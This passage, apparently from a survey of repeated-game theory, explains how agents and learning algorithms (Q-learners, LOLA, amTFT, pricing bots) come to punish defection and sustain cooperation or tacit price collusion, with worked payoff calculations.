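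An agent that defects on a cooperating partner gains 2 points now but loses 3 in the next round, so the threat of punishment deters defection if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. During its punishment, A could defect and get 1 instead of 0, but the punishment would then restart and A would lose another 3 points in the next round. A therefore accepts the punishment if δ ≥ 1/3. B gets 5 while punishing, so it has no reason to hold back. The pair is in subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at least 2/3.

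This punishment is severe at first and then lenient, a structure economists call "stick and carrot." A accepts a payoff of 0, which is below its minmax payoff of 1, only because cooperation resumes right afterward. With two rounds of submission instead of one, the threshold falls to about 0.58, but with three it rises to about 0.69, because a less patient deviator would rather defect forever than submit for that long. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) show that stick-and-carrot punishments are sufficient in a much broader class of games, in which conditions change over time and the players can pay each other.

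### Punishing agents that refuse to punish

In the prisoner's dilemma, B gains by punishing a submissive A, but in other games punishers lose, sometimes more than their targets do. Fudenberg and Maskin use their attack game, described earlier, to show how serious this problem can be. Both agents get 1 if they cooperate and −1 if they attack each other, while a lone attacker gets −2 and its target 0. In the earlier pattern, where both attack in a quarter of the rounds, each averages 0.5 per round. If A refuses to attack when the pattern requires it, B can punish A by attacking alone. Compared with that average, this lowers A's payoff by 0.5 per round and B's by 2.5.

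B will do this only if refusing would be worse, so A must threaten to punish B for not punishing. Suppose B has to attack for t rounds, and A would answer a refusal with a punishment of s rounds. Ignoring discounting, B gets 1 in total if it refuses, because it cooperates once and then gets 0 in each round of its own punishment. Over the same s + 1 rounds, complying gives B −2t + 0.5(s + 1 − t). Complying is at least as good if

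s ≥ 5t + 1

A 2-round punishment must therefore be enforced by the threat of an 11-round one, which must be enforced by the threat of a 56-round one, and so on. Robert Aumann, Lloyd Shapley and Ariel Rubinstein used such chains in earlier proofs for agents that do not discount the future. The chain fails when agents do discount, because they give almost no weight to the later rounds of a very long punishment.

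Fudenberg and Maskin's mutual punishment, which restarts whenever either agent departs from it, avoids the escalation. In this game, one round of mutual attack is enough at δ = 0.9. An agent that refuses to take part gains 1 point by getting 0 instead of −1, but then loses about 1.4 points because the agents repeat the round. The same short punishment therefore deters both the original breach and the refusal to punish.

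Someone who saw only the punishment round would see two agents harming themselves and each other when both would be better off cooperating. Even an agent that has never deviated takes part, and its partner would punish it if it didn't.

### Why not forgive and start again?

Subgame perfection requires that no agent gain by backing out of a punishment alone. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, object that both agents might agree to back out together. Suppose that one of two grim trigger players defects. Both now face an average of 1 per round, when they could get 3 by cooperating. If they can talk, the victim may propose that they overlook the breach and go on cooperating, and the deviator will accept. But an agent that expects this offer is not deterred from defecting, so the threat of punishment no longer sustains cooperation.

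Farrell and Maskin therefore propose a stricter test, which Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray developed independently at the same time. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if there is no history after which both agents would do better by switching to the play it prescribes after some other history. Grim trigger fails because both agents prefer the cooperative phase to the punishment phase. Constant defection passes because it prescribes the same play after every history, so the agents have nothing better to switch to.

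In an unpublished 1983 paper, Farrell conjectured that constant defection was the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that would survive renegotiation. *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) refuted this. If the agents are patient enough, every outcome that the folk theorem covers survives, because the punisher can profit from the punishment.

In the repaired version of tit-for-tat, with δ = 0.9, continued cooperation is worth 30 to each agent. When B starts punishing A, the remaining game is worth 27 to A and 32 to B. A would like to skip the punishment, but B would lose 2 points by agreeing.

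Farrell and Maskin generalize this to other two-player games. Patient agents can sustain an agreed pair of payoffs only if each can punish the other in a way that leaves the punished player with less than its agreed payoff, even if that player responds as well as it can, while the punisher gets at least its own agreed payoff. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in the proof that these conditions are sufficient and replaced them with slightly more demanding ones. The prisoner's dilemma example does not depend on that proof, because its payoffs can be compared directly.

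Other games have no such punishment. In the attack game, an agent can hold its partner below 0.5 only by attacking more than half the time, and it then averages less than 0 itself. The pattern that gives both agents 0.5 is therefore not renegotiation-proof, even though it is subgame-perfect. Losing this pattern matters little, because both agents would be better off cooperating in every round. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) shows that in almost all two-player games, sufficiently patient agents have at least one weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium for which no other outcome is better for both.

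The strength of the objection depends on what past events can make agents do. Farrell and Maskin acknowledge that one could treat the past as wholly irrelevant because it cannot be changed, but then no threat would ever work. They take a middle position, in which the past can determine which agent does better from now on but cannot make both agents accept something worse for both. The objection also assumes that the agents can negotiate. Two programs that follow fixed rules and have no way to communicate cannot agree to cancel a punishment, so even a mutually harmful threat may remain credible.

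### Price wars without a culprit

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) considers firms that, unlike the agents discussed so far, cannot see exactly what the others did. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the market price depends on total output and on random changes in demand. The firms see the price but not the state of demand or one another's output. A low price may therefore mean that demand was weak or that a rival produced more than its agreed share.

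The firms keep output low and prices high until the price falls below a certain level, the trigger price. They then produce the larger amounts they would choose if they played only once, which drives the price down. After a fixed number of periods, they restrict their output again. Overproducing raises a firm's profit today, but it raises the chance of a price war. In equilibrium, the expected loss from the added risk just offsets the gain from producing slightly more.

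The prisoner's dilemma can illustrate the logic if 5, 3, 1 and 0 are average payoffs and the agents see only whether a round went well or badly. Suppose that δ = 0.9 and that a round goes badly with probability 10 percent if both cooperate and 50 percent if one defects. After a bad round, both defect for five rounds and then return to cooperation. Let V be the value of the game in a cooperative round and W its value at the start of a price war. Then

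V = 3 + 0.9 × (0.9V + 0.1W)

W = 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵V

which gives a V of about 24.6 and a W of about 18.6. An agent that defects in a cooperative round gains 2 points. It also raises the chance of a war by 40 percentage points, which costs it 0.9 × 0.4 × (V − W), or about 2.15 points. The threat therefore works, though only just. With wars of four rounds the cost would be about 1.9, and defecting would pay.

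Because the threat works, neither agent ever defects in a cooperative round. But on average, one cooperative round in ten still goes badly by chance, and each bad round leads to five rounds of mutual punishment. The agents therefore spend a third of their time punishing each other.

The agents also know that a bad round was bad luck, since each can work out that the other had no reason to defect. Green and Porter explain that firms in this position don't ignore a low price because, if they did, it would have no consequences and overproducing would be profitable. No firm cheats in equilibrium, so a policy of sparing the innocent would cancel every price war and remove the incentive to cooperate. Once a war has begun, no firm can gain by being the only one to leave it, since each is already producing the amount that is best for it given what the others produce.

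The price war also hits every firm, because they all sell the same product at the same price, so they could not single out a firm they suspected. Green and Porter note that firms that design the arrangement to maximize their expected profits will restrict output less than a monopolist would. They accept lower profits in normal times so that price wars can be rarer or shorter.

All firms are worse off at the start of a price war than in normal times, so the arrangement would fail Farrell and Maskin's test. If firms could meet after each bad month and agree to overlook it, the threat of a price war would no longer restrain them. The model is therefore most convincing for firms that cannot easily renegotiate, or that understand what they would lose if they did.

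Green and Porter believe that American railroads in the 1880s fit the model well. In their example, which uses estimates close to Porter's for the rail freight cartel, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. In the model, this price pattern is a sign that the cartel is working. Economists had usually interpreted such price wars as attacks on firms trying to enter the market or as the collapse of a cartel. Some had concluded that regulators need not intervene, since competition seemed to be breaking out by itself.

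### Learning algorithms that start price wars

Green and Porter's firms know how the market works and can calculate their best strategies. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Q-learning algorithms would learn similar strategies by trial and error. Two algorithms repeatedly chose among 15 output levels, from 70 to 105. Each would produce 100 under competition and 75 under full collusion. Demand was randomly high or low in each period, and the algorithms saw only the last price. About a third of the possible prices could have resulted from more than one combination of demand and rival output.

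The researchers ran 1,000 sessions and let each continue until neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The algorithms' profits averaged 76 on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 100 is the profit from full collusion.

They then forced one trained algorithm to raise its output while holding demand constant. On average, the other algorithm raised its own output in response, and both gradually returned to their earlier levels. The response was stronger when demand was low, because the resulting price was too low for a demand shock to explain, and milder when demand was high, because the deviation could then be mistaken for a shock.

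The algorithms respond only to the price, so a drop in demand sets off a price war just as a deviation does, and they punish a partner that did not deviate. Calzolari and colleagues conclude, as Green and Porter did, that if the algorithms did not punish drops in demand, one of them could disguise its deviations as drops in demand.

The algorithms also learned to end a punishment without counting rounds. They remember only one period, so they cannot fight a price war for ten periods and then stop, as Green and Porter's firms do. Instead, they respond to a low price by increasing output, but not by enough to keep the price as low as it was. The price partly recovers, the next response is milder, and the price war gradually ends.

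| Average profit gain (0 = competition, 100 = full collusion) | Constant demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms see each other's output | 84.2 | 79.7 |
| Algorithms see only the price | 89.6 | 76.3 |

Randomness in demand reduced the gain by 4.4 points when the algorithms could see each other's output and by 13.4 points when they saw only the price. Calzolari and colleagues attribute the roughly 9-point difference to imperfect monitoring. When they made the demand shocks much larger, the effect grew to more than 17 points, but the algorithms still reached 72 on the scale.

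These results are good evidence that simple learners can come to punish bad luck without being instructed to. They are weaker evidence of how any one pair behaves, because the learned strategies varied considerably between sessions and the smooth pattern of punishment and recovery appears only in the average.

### Tit-for-tat and mistakes

Unlike fading punishments, tit-for-tat can prolong retaliation after a single mistake. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, are cooperating and A defects once by mistake. B retaliates, A retaliates in turn, and they alternate defections until one of them makes another mistake. Each defection after the first copies the partner's last move, even though neither agent meant to break the agreement.

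The loss does not depend on how rare the mistakes are. Suppose each player plays the wrong action with the same small probability, e. The pair is always in one of three modes: mutual cooperation, alternating defection, or mutual defection. A mistake by either player moves the pair from mutual cooperation or mutual defection into alternation, which happens with a probability of about 2e per round. During alternation, one player is about to defect and the other to cooperate. If the first cooperates by mistake, the pair returns to mutual cooperation. If the second defects by mistake, the pair moves to mutual defection. Each of these happens with probability e.

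In the long run, the pair must enter each mode as often as it leaves it. It therefore spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. A player's average payoff is

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

Two players who chose every action by tossing a coin would get the same average payoff. Rarer mistakes make each mode last longer but don't change the share of time spent in each, so only players who never make mistakes get the full payoff of 3.

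Generous tit-for-tat repairs this by sometimes letting a defection pass. After the partner defects, the player cooperates anyway with probability g and retaliates with probability 1 − g. Too much generosity would invite exploitation. A partner that defects once gains 2 points, then faces retaliation with probability 1 − g, which costs it 3 points. The threat deters if

2 ≤ 3δ(1 − g), or g ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ)

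The limit on g is 1/3 for agents with δ close to 1 and about 0.26 at δ = 0.9. A partner that always defected would get 5 from each forgiven defection and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4g. This exceeds 3 only if g is above 1/2, so the limit for patient agents remains 1/3.

With g = 1/3, the alternation that follows a mistake lasts three rounds on average, including the mistake. Alternating players average 2.5 points per round instead of 3, so each player loses about 1.5 points per mistake. If each player errs in 1 percent of rounds, a mistake occurs in about 2 percent of rounds, and the average payoff is about 2.97, compared with 2.25 for ordinary tit-for-tat.

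Generosity does not make retaliation worthwhile for the agent that carries it out. As long as g is below the limit, an agent facing a generous tit-for-tat player does best by cooperating, even right after that player has defected. The simple penal code described earlier solves both problems. An agent that defects by mistake accepts one round of punishment, and cooperation then resumes, so each player loses only about 1 point per mistake.

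But this requires the agents to agree on who broke the agreement. If B wrongly believes that A defected, B will punish A and expect A to submit, but A will see the punishment as an unprovoked breach. Each may then punish the other in good faith, and an observer with an accurate record would see B as the aggressor.

### Testing before punishing

An agent can also reduce wrongful punishment by waiting for more evidence. The Test-then-Punish strategies of Capitaine and colleagues, described earlier, compare a partner's actions with the agreed probabilities. After every round, the version that limits false punishment multiplies a score by the probability of the partner's latest action, estimated from the partner's record so far, and divides it by the agreed probability. The score tends not to grow if the partner complies, because the two probabilities are soon about equal, but it eventually rises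 without limit if the partner deviates in a consistent way.

Suppose two agents have agreed to cooperate and defect with equal probability, and want the chance of ever punishing a compliant agent to be at most 5 percent. The strategy then punishes an agent when its score reaches 40. If one agent defects in every round, its score after n rounds is 2ⁿ/(n + 1), which passes 40 in the ninth round. Lowering the risk of wrongful punishment to 1 percent would require a threshold of 200, which the defector's score would not pass until round 12.

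Subtler deviations take much longer to detect. An agent that defects 60 percent of the time instead of 50 would typically reach the threshold of 40 only after about 300 rounds. It profits in the meantime, so agents must be more patient for the delayed punishment to deter them. If immediate punishment would require a δ of 1/2, punishment after nine rounds requires about 0.93, and punishment after 300 rounds requires about 0.998. Capitaine and colleagues do not try to deter very small deviations, since an agent gains little from them.

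With the running score, an agent that has complied for a long time can also deviate for a while without detection, because it has built up so much favorable evidence. The other version prevents this by dividing the game into blocks of rounds and judging each block separately.

However, each block has its own risk of a false alarm. If that risk is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63 percent after 1,000 blocks. Capitaine and colleagues prove that in this version, even agents that follow the agreement perfectly will almost always end up punishing each other forever. With long enough blocks, this happens so late that it barely reduces the discounted payoffs. But longer blocks also give a deviator more time before the next test, and it can take its most profitable actions at the start of a block without changing the totals.

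Capitaine and colleagues suggest using the running score where fairness matters or agents are averse to risk, and the blocks where deviators are likely to adapt to the test. Because the punishment is permanent, this choice matters more than it would for Green and Porter's firms, which respond to a false alarm with a price war of limited length and then cooperate again.

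## What does a learning agent need in order to discover punishment?

A Q-learning agent has no instruction to punish, so it defects in response to a partner's defection only if its table holds a higher value for defecting than for cooperating in that situation. To learn such values, it has to remember what its partner did, give enough weight to future payoffs, and try both actions often enough to see what follows. Its partner also has to change slowly enough for past experience to remain useful.

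### Memory

Suppose two agents remember nothing. Each has a table with only two entries, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and its situation after a round is the same whatever happened. The value it expects from later rounds is therefore the same for both actions and cancels out when it compares them. If the partner cooperates with probability x, the entries settle at a difference of

Q(defect) − Q(cooperate) = (5x + 1 − x) − 3x = 1 + x

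Defecting always earns an agent between 1 and 2 points more than cooperating, however patient the agents are. Neither agent can punish a defection, because neither can respond to anything the other did.

Memoryless learners may still cooperate some of the time. Bertrand and colleagues describe earlier work by Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza in which such learners can settle at a point where the two entries are equal. Bertrand and colleagues consider this partial cooperation an artifact of the missing memory. No threat sustains it, so cooperation alone does not show that learning agents punish.

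*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) reports the same obstacle in more complex games. In its game Coins, two players move around a small board collecting colored coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. An agent that sees only the current screen cannot tell whether its partner has been taking coins of the agent's color. Memory makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because it is still an equilibrium for both agents to always defect.

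One round of memory can be enough. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Ueda, 2022) studies agents that remember two rounds, which gives them 65,536 deterministic strategies instead of the 16 available with one round. Ueda proves that equilibria between learners with short memories remain equilibria when the learners can remember more. If the partner's response depends only on the last round, the learner's best reply does too.

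Against a partner that ignores history, the best reply is to defect in every round, so memory is useful to a learner only if its partner's behavior also depends on the past. Punishment is hard to get started because each agent has a reason to learn conditional cooperation only if the other already has some version of it.

### Which punishments can learners settle on?

In Usui and Ueda's model, two agents take turns learning the best reply to the other's fixed strategy. The pair is in a symmetric equilibrium if both have the same strategy and neither would change it. Of the sixteen strategies that use one round of memory and no randomness, only grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift and always defect can form such an equilibrium, apart from special cases that require an exact discount factor.

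Tit-for-tat fails because a learner facing a tit-for-tat partner will learn to forgive. As shown earlier, a patient agent gains more by forgiving a defection than by retaliating, and a learner's table eventually reflects the difference. Grim trigger passes if δ is above 1/2, the threshold already derived for it.

Win-stay, lose-shift has a milder punishment. Suppose two agents with this strategy are cooperating and A defects. A gets 5 and repeats its action, while B gets 0 and switches to defection. Both get 1 in the next round, so both switch to cooperation. A gained 2 points by defecting and then lost 2 in the single round of mutual defection, so the threat works only if

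δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1

No agent that discounts the future at all meets this condition. But if mutual cooperation gives each agent 4 points instead of 3, a defector gains only 1 point and then loses 3 in the round of punishment. The threshold falls to (5 − 4)/(4 − 1) = 1/3. A small change in the payoffs can therefore determine whether learners can sustain this form of punishment, even if their memory and patience stay the same.

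### Enough experience of breach and response

Usui and Ueda also simulated a Q-learner playing against a partner with a fixed strategy. The payoffs were 6, 4, 1 and 0, and the learner chose at random in 1 percent of rounds. When the partner played win-stay, lose-shift, the Q-learner came to play the same strategy at δ = 0.9 and to always defect at δ = 0.2. The threshold for δ in this game is 2/3.

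The learner at δ = 0.9 had to detect a small difference, because the punishment is so short. After mutual cooperation, cooperating again is worth 40 points and defecting is worth 39.3. Against grim trigger, cooperating is still worth 40 points, but defecting is worth only 15.

But the learner can break an agreement with a grim trigger partner only once, because the two never return to mutual cooperation. In the simulation, the learner still learned to play grim trigger, but several entries in its table stayed far from their correct values. Harsh punishments are therefore easier to notice, but they give the learner less practice. Ueda points out that occasional errors by the partner would solve this problem, since they let the learner revisit every situation.

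### From mutual defection to cooperation

An equilibrium analysis identifies which strategies learners can settle on, but not how they reach them. Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners can move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift. Their agents share a single Q-table, so they always have the same strategy. In the simplest version the agents never explore, and the proof requires optimistic starting values, meaning that the initial values of some actions are too high.

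A numerical example shows the steps. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 4, δ = 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. The agents start by defecting in every situation, with these entries:

| Situation | Entry for cooperating | Entry for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| After mutual defection | 15 | 20 |
| After mutual cooperation | 30 | 32 |

Mutual defection forever is worth only 10, so the entry of 20 falls a little in every round. After 69 rounds it drops below 15, and both agents switch to cooperation together. They get 4 each, but defecting after mutual cooperation still has the higher value in their table, so they alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Each return to mutual defection gives them only 1 each and lowers the entry of 32. The second return lowers that entry below 30, and from then on both agents cooperate in every round.

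The agents now play win-stay, lose-shift, although neither has ever defected alone. Their rule of punishing a one-sided defection by defecting is left over from their starting values, and they have never used it or experienced its effects.

The guarantee is weaker when the agents explore. If the step size and the exploration rate are small enough, the agents very probably reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating strategy from the middle of the example, which cooperates only after mutual defection. In simulations, cooperation became more likely as exploration decreased, and it disappeared when the agents explored 20 percent of the time. At that rate, random defections interrupt cooperation so often that win-stay, lose-shift is no longer an equilibrium. Agents that used a neural network instead of a table also moved from defection to win-stay, lose-shift.

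This proof relies heavily on the shared table, which ensures that both agents try cooperating in the same round. An agent that tried it alone would get 0. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which agents with separate tables mostly play win-stay, lose-shift on average but keep switching between strategies.

### A partner that holds still

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) show that much depends on how fast other agents learn. They simulated 2,500 agents, each with one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected. At every step, each agent adjusted both probabilities in the direction that would most increase its average payoff against the others.

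In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b. Let r be the partner's reciprocity, which is how much likelier the partner is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. One more act of cooperation then costs c and brings back br on average, so an agent facing this partner learns to cooperate more if

br > c

A partner that always cooperates has an r of 0 and therefore teaches others to defect.

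With b = 1 and c = 1/2, a population whose agents all learned at the same speed ended in constant defection. When learning speeds varied, the population reached generous tit-for-tat, forgave about half of all defections, and earned nearly the highest possible joint payoff. In both populations the agents first stopped forgiving defections. But where speeds varied, the slow learners were still reciprocating cooperation at that point, so they served as stable partners without being designed to, and the others could profit by cooperating again.

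*Reinforcement Learning, Collusion, and the Folk Theorem* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2024) gives a more general result for agents that remember a fixed number of rounds. It studies q-replicator dynamics, a family of learning rules that includes several standard methods for gradually shifting a strategy toward higher payoffs. For any feasible and individually rational payoffs, some strategies produce those payoffs and attract learners that start close enough to those strategies.

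The folk theorem's wide range of outcomes therefore remains possible when agents learn. Depending on where they start, learners can converge to fair cooperation, lopsided arrangements or outcomes close to constant defection. The theorem does not guarantee that agents with arbitrary starting strategies will end up punishing defection.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues also treat strategies as equivalent if they differ only in situations that never arise during play, because they earn the same rewards. If two agents cooperate without errors or experiments, one of them could lose its readiness to punish and neither would earn any less at first. Agents may therefore need to explore to maintain a threat as well as to discover it.

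### Q-learners compared with people

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learners with people in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The versions differed in the payoff for mutual cooperation, which was 32, 40 or 48, and in the discount factor, which took four values. For the human players, the discount factor was the probability of another round. The other payoffs were fixed at 50 for defecting on a cooperator, 12 for cooperating with a defector, and 25 for mutual defection.

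For each version, the researchers trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners with one round of memory. Training stopped once neither agent's strategy had changed for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds. The researchers also recruited 240 people to play four of the versions and took the human data for the other eight from earlier experiments. The table shows how often Q-learners and people cooperated.

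| δ | Mutual cooperation pays 32 | Mutual cooperation pays 40 | Mutual cooperation pays 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Q-learners 0%, people 8% | Q-learners 0%, people 21% | Q-learners 3%, people 45% |
| 0.75 | Q-learners 0%, people 19% | Q-learners 0.4%, people 60% | Q-learners 31%, people 68% |
| 0.90 | Q-learners 9%, people 36% | Q-learners 39%, people 80% | Q-learners 66%, people 89% |
| 0.95 | Q-learners 38%, people 52% | Q-learners 55%, people 83% | Q-learners 60%, people 88% |

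People cooperated more in every version, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of them. Both groups generally cooperated more when the future mattered more or cooperation brought higher payoffs.

The Q-learners and people also punished differently. In the four versions with a δ of at least 0.9 and a cooperation payoff of at least 40, variants of tit-for-tat and grim trigger accounted for 83 to 95 percent of the strategies that the researchers estimated for people. Of the Q-learners, 6 to 19 percent learned tit-for-tat, 10 to 18 percent learned win-stay, lose-shift, and none learned grim trigger. Even with two or three rounds of memory, at most 0.1 percent of Q-learners adopted any form of grim trigger.

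When the payoff for mutual cooperation was 48, most Q-learners with a δ of at least 0.9 learned the alternating strategy, which Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift. Two agents that play it cooperate every second round. The strategy is poor at enforcing cooperation because agents that use it defect after cooperation and cooperate after mutual defection. Its share rose from 56 to 64 percent as δ increased from 0.90 to 0.95, which explains why cooperation fell slightly.

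More exploration raised or lowered cooperation, depending on the payoff for mutual cooperation. In the main experiment, random exploration alone would test each table entry about 20 times. At δ = 0.95, increasing this to 1,000 tests raised cooperation from 55 to 85 percent when mutual cooperation paid 40, and from 60 to 91 percent when it paid 48. When mutual cooperation paid 32, cooperation fell from 38 to about 8 percent.

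The condition for win-stay, lose-shift helps explain this contrast. When mutual cooperation yields 32 points, a player gains 18 by defecting and loses only 7 in the round of mutual defection that follows, so the punishment cannot deter defection. When mutual cooperation yields 40, the player gains 10 and loses 15, which is enough to deter defection if δ is at least 2/3. Kasberger and colleagues describe win-stay, lose-shift as an equilibrium in the 32-point version as well, but these payoffs rule that out. When learners explored little, about 10 percent still adopted the strategy in that version, probably because they had tried defecting too few times to learn that it was more profitable.

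However, equilibrium conditions don't fully explain how often agents cooperate. With a cooperation payoff of 40 and δ = 0.9, more exploration cut cooperation from 39 percent to about 20 percent, even though win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium.

When groups of ten learners changed partners between games, as people do in laboratory experiments, the alternating strategy disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Cooperation stayed below 10 percent in most versions. Pairs that started new games with the same partner still relied mainly on win-stay, lose-shift and the alternating strategy, even though each new game gave them another chance to cooperate, which might have made grim trigger easier to learn. Kasberger and colleagues note that the larger groups also trained for longer, which may have contributed to the difference.

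These results describe one simple learning method, and the finding that Q-learners don't use grim trigger holds only for fixed pairs. Still, they show that a designer cannot infer from the game alone how a learner will punish.

### Learning to leave a defector

An agent that can leave its partner has another way to punish. In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) trained populations of 20 Q-learners on the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, either partner could end the relationship, and both then returned to a pool to be randomly rematched. The agents knew nothing about a new partner's past.

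The agents learned to defect when they first met a partner, and usually stayed for a second round. After that, most either played tit-for-tat or always cooperated, and many left any partner that defected. Cooperation stabilized at about 75 percent after five million training episodes of 20 rounds each. When the researchers rematched everyone at random after every round, the agents learned to defect.

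The opening defection resembles the hazing period that Berker and Conitzer designed for agents that can escape retaliation, but here the agents learned it themselves. With these payoffs, one round of hazing should not be enough to deter desertion, because a deserter gains 2 points by exploiting its partner and loses 2 when it starts again with mutual defection. Russell and colleagues point out that leaving had a further disadvantage in their population, because cooperators tended to be in lasting relationships already and defectors were left to meet one another.

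Some agents learned to exploit a new partner that cooperated at the first meeting, then leave before the partner could retaliate. More flexibility didn't help either. When agents could learn separate rules for the first, second and later rounds of a relationship, cooperation reached only about 60 percent after ten million episodes, and most agents defected in both of the first two rounds.

### Shaping what the partner learns

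The learners described so far adapt to their partners without considering that the partners are adapting to them. In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its strategy partly for its effect on what the partner will learn. LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness," made the idea widely known after Jakob Foerster and colleagues published it in 2018.

An ordinary gradient learner changes its strategy in the direction that earns more against the partner's current strategy. A LOLA agent first predicts the partner's next learning step. If a and b stand for the two agents' strategies and V for their expected payoffs, agent A tries to increase

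V_A(a, b + η × the gradient of V_B with respect to b)

where η is the size of B's learning step. Because B's gradient depends on a, A can change its own strategy to influence the direction in which B learns.

Wolfe and Plotkin's condition shows why this can produce a threat. B learns to cooperate if A's reciprocity is above c/b, where b is the benefit of cooperation. An ordinary learner ignores this effect and may let its reciprocity decline. A shaping agent has a reason to keep its reciprocity high, because it benefits once B learns to cooperate. Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while independent learners defected.

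An agent using LOLA needs to know or estimate its partner's strategy and learning rule. *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché) describes a variant that estimates the strategy from the partner's actions. Lerer and Peysakhovich add that shaping requires an interaction long enough for the partner to learn. A more recent method, *Advantage Alignment* (Duque and colleagues, 2025), builds reciprocity into the learning rule without explicitly calculating the partner's learning step. It makes actions that benefit the partner more likely if the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, and less likely if it has gone badly.

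### Agents built to punish

Designers can also give an agent a punishment rule and use learning only to fill in the details. Lerer and Peysakhovich did this with amTFT ("approximate Markov tit-for-tat"). Before meeting a partner, the agent practices against itself to learn two ways of playing, one that maximizes the sum of both players' payoffs and one that maximizes only its own.

During the game, amTFT compares each of its partner's actions with the one the cooperative strategy would take. It simulates how the game would continue after each action and records the difference in the partner's payoff as a debit. When the running total passes a threshold, amTFT calculates how many rounds of selfish play would reduce the partner's payoff by more than the total multiplied by a safety factor above 1. It punishes for that long and then cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

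In the prisoner's dilemma, a single defection creates a debit of 2 points. With a safety factor of 1.5, the punishment has to reduce the partner's total payoff by more than 3 points. Each round of mutual defection reduces it by 2, so without discounting amTFT would defect for two rounds.

In Coins, two amTFT agents averaged 63 points each, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators and 2 for two defectors. A partner earned 33 points more by cooperating than by defecting against amTFT, but 41 points less by cooperating than by defecting against an unconditional cooperator. A version of grim trigger that punished any departure from the recommended action averaged only 2 points against itself, because players can often reach the same coin by several equally good paths and it punished harmless detours. Because amTFT measures what the partner gained, it avoids this mistake.

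Lerer and Peysakhovich also paired new selfish learners with a fixed teacher. Learners paired with an unconditional cooperator or a defector learned to take every coin, while those paired with amTFT learned to cooperate. amTFT gave them a partner that already punished and didn't change while they learned, which two beginners usually lack.

Clifton and Riché address the harder case in which both agents continue to learn after deployment. A partner's bad move may then be an attempt to exploit, a random experiment or a sign that the partner is still learning. In their method, learning tit-for-tat, the agent therefore judges whether its partner is *trying to learn* to cooperate. It fits two models to the partner's recent actions, one of an agent learning to maximize the joint payoff and one that allows any behavior. If the second model fits clearly better, the agent punishes for one episode of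 20 rounds.

Two such agents learned to cooperate in both the prisoner's dilemma and Coins. Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that simulated the test and acted selfishly only when it predicted it would pass. Play against the exploiter converged to cooperation too, which suggests that the exploiter had learned to anticipate the punishment.

When amTFT punishes, it plays for its own payoff, and the harm to its partner is a side effect. Learning tit-for-tat instead has a separate punishment strategy, trained only to minimize the partner's reward. While punishing, it has the same goal as a hostile agent and differs only in that it starts after detecting a breach and stops after a fixed time.

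The agents in these experiments also announce when they are punishing. The partner then doesn't retaliate or treat the punishment as evidence of defection, which prevents the cycles of mutual retaliation that affect ordinary tit-for-tat. But an agent that falsely claimed to be punishing could harm its partner without provoking a response.

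## Do pricing algorithms really punish price cuts?

Two sellers that compete on price face much the same problem as two players in the prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both charge a high price, but each can win customers from the other by charging less. If two learning algorithms keep prices high anyway, each may have learned that a price cut sets off a price war, in which case the threat of punishment sustains collusion. Or each may have failed to learn that a price cut would be profitable. Since 2020, researchers have argued over which explanation fits one set of simulations.

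### Two algorithms and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers whose products are similar but not identical. Each unit costs 1 to make. If each seller maximizes its own profit in a single period, both charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. If they maximize their joint profit, both charge about 1.93 and earn 0.338 each.

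A Q-learning algorithm set the price for each seller. It chose among 15 prices, from 1.43 to 1.97, and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. That gave it 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 entries. The discount factor was 0.95. The algorithms began by choosing prices at random and then experimented less and less. Their strategies took between about 400,000 and several million periods to settle.

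The researchers measured profit gain on a scale where 0 percent is competition and 100 percent is full collusion. They tried 10,000 combinations of the step size and the speed at which experimentation faded, with 1,000 sessions for each. The average profit gain ranged from 70 to 90 percent, and was 85 percent in the combination they examined most closely. It fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

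### Forcing a price cut

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers ran a forced-deviation test on each trained pair of algorithms. They made one algorithm cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies again and recorded how the other algorithm responded.

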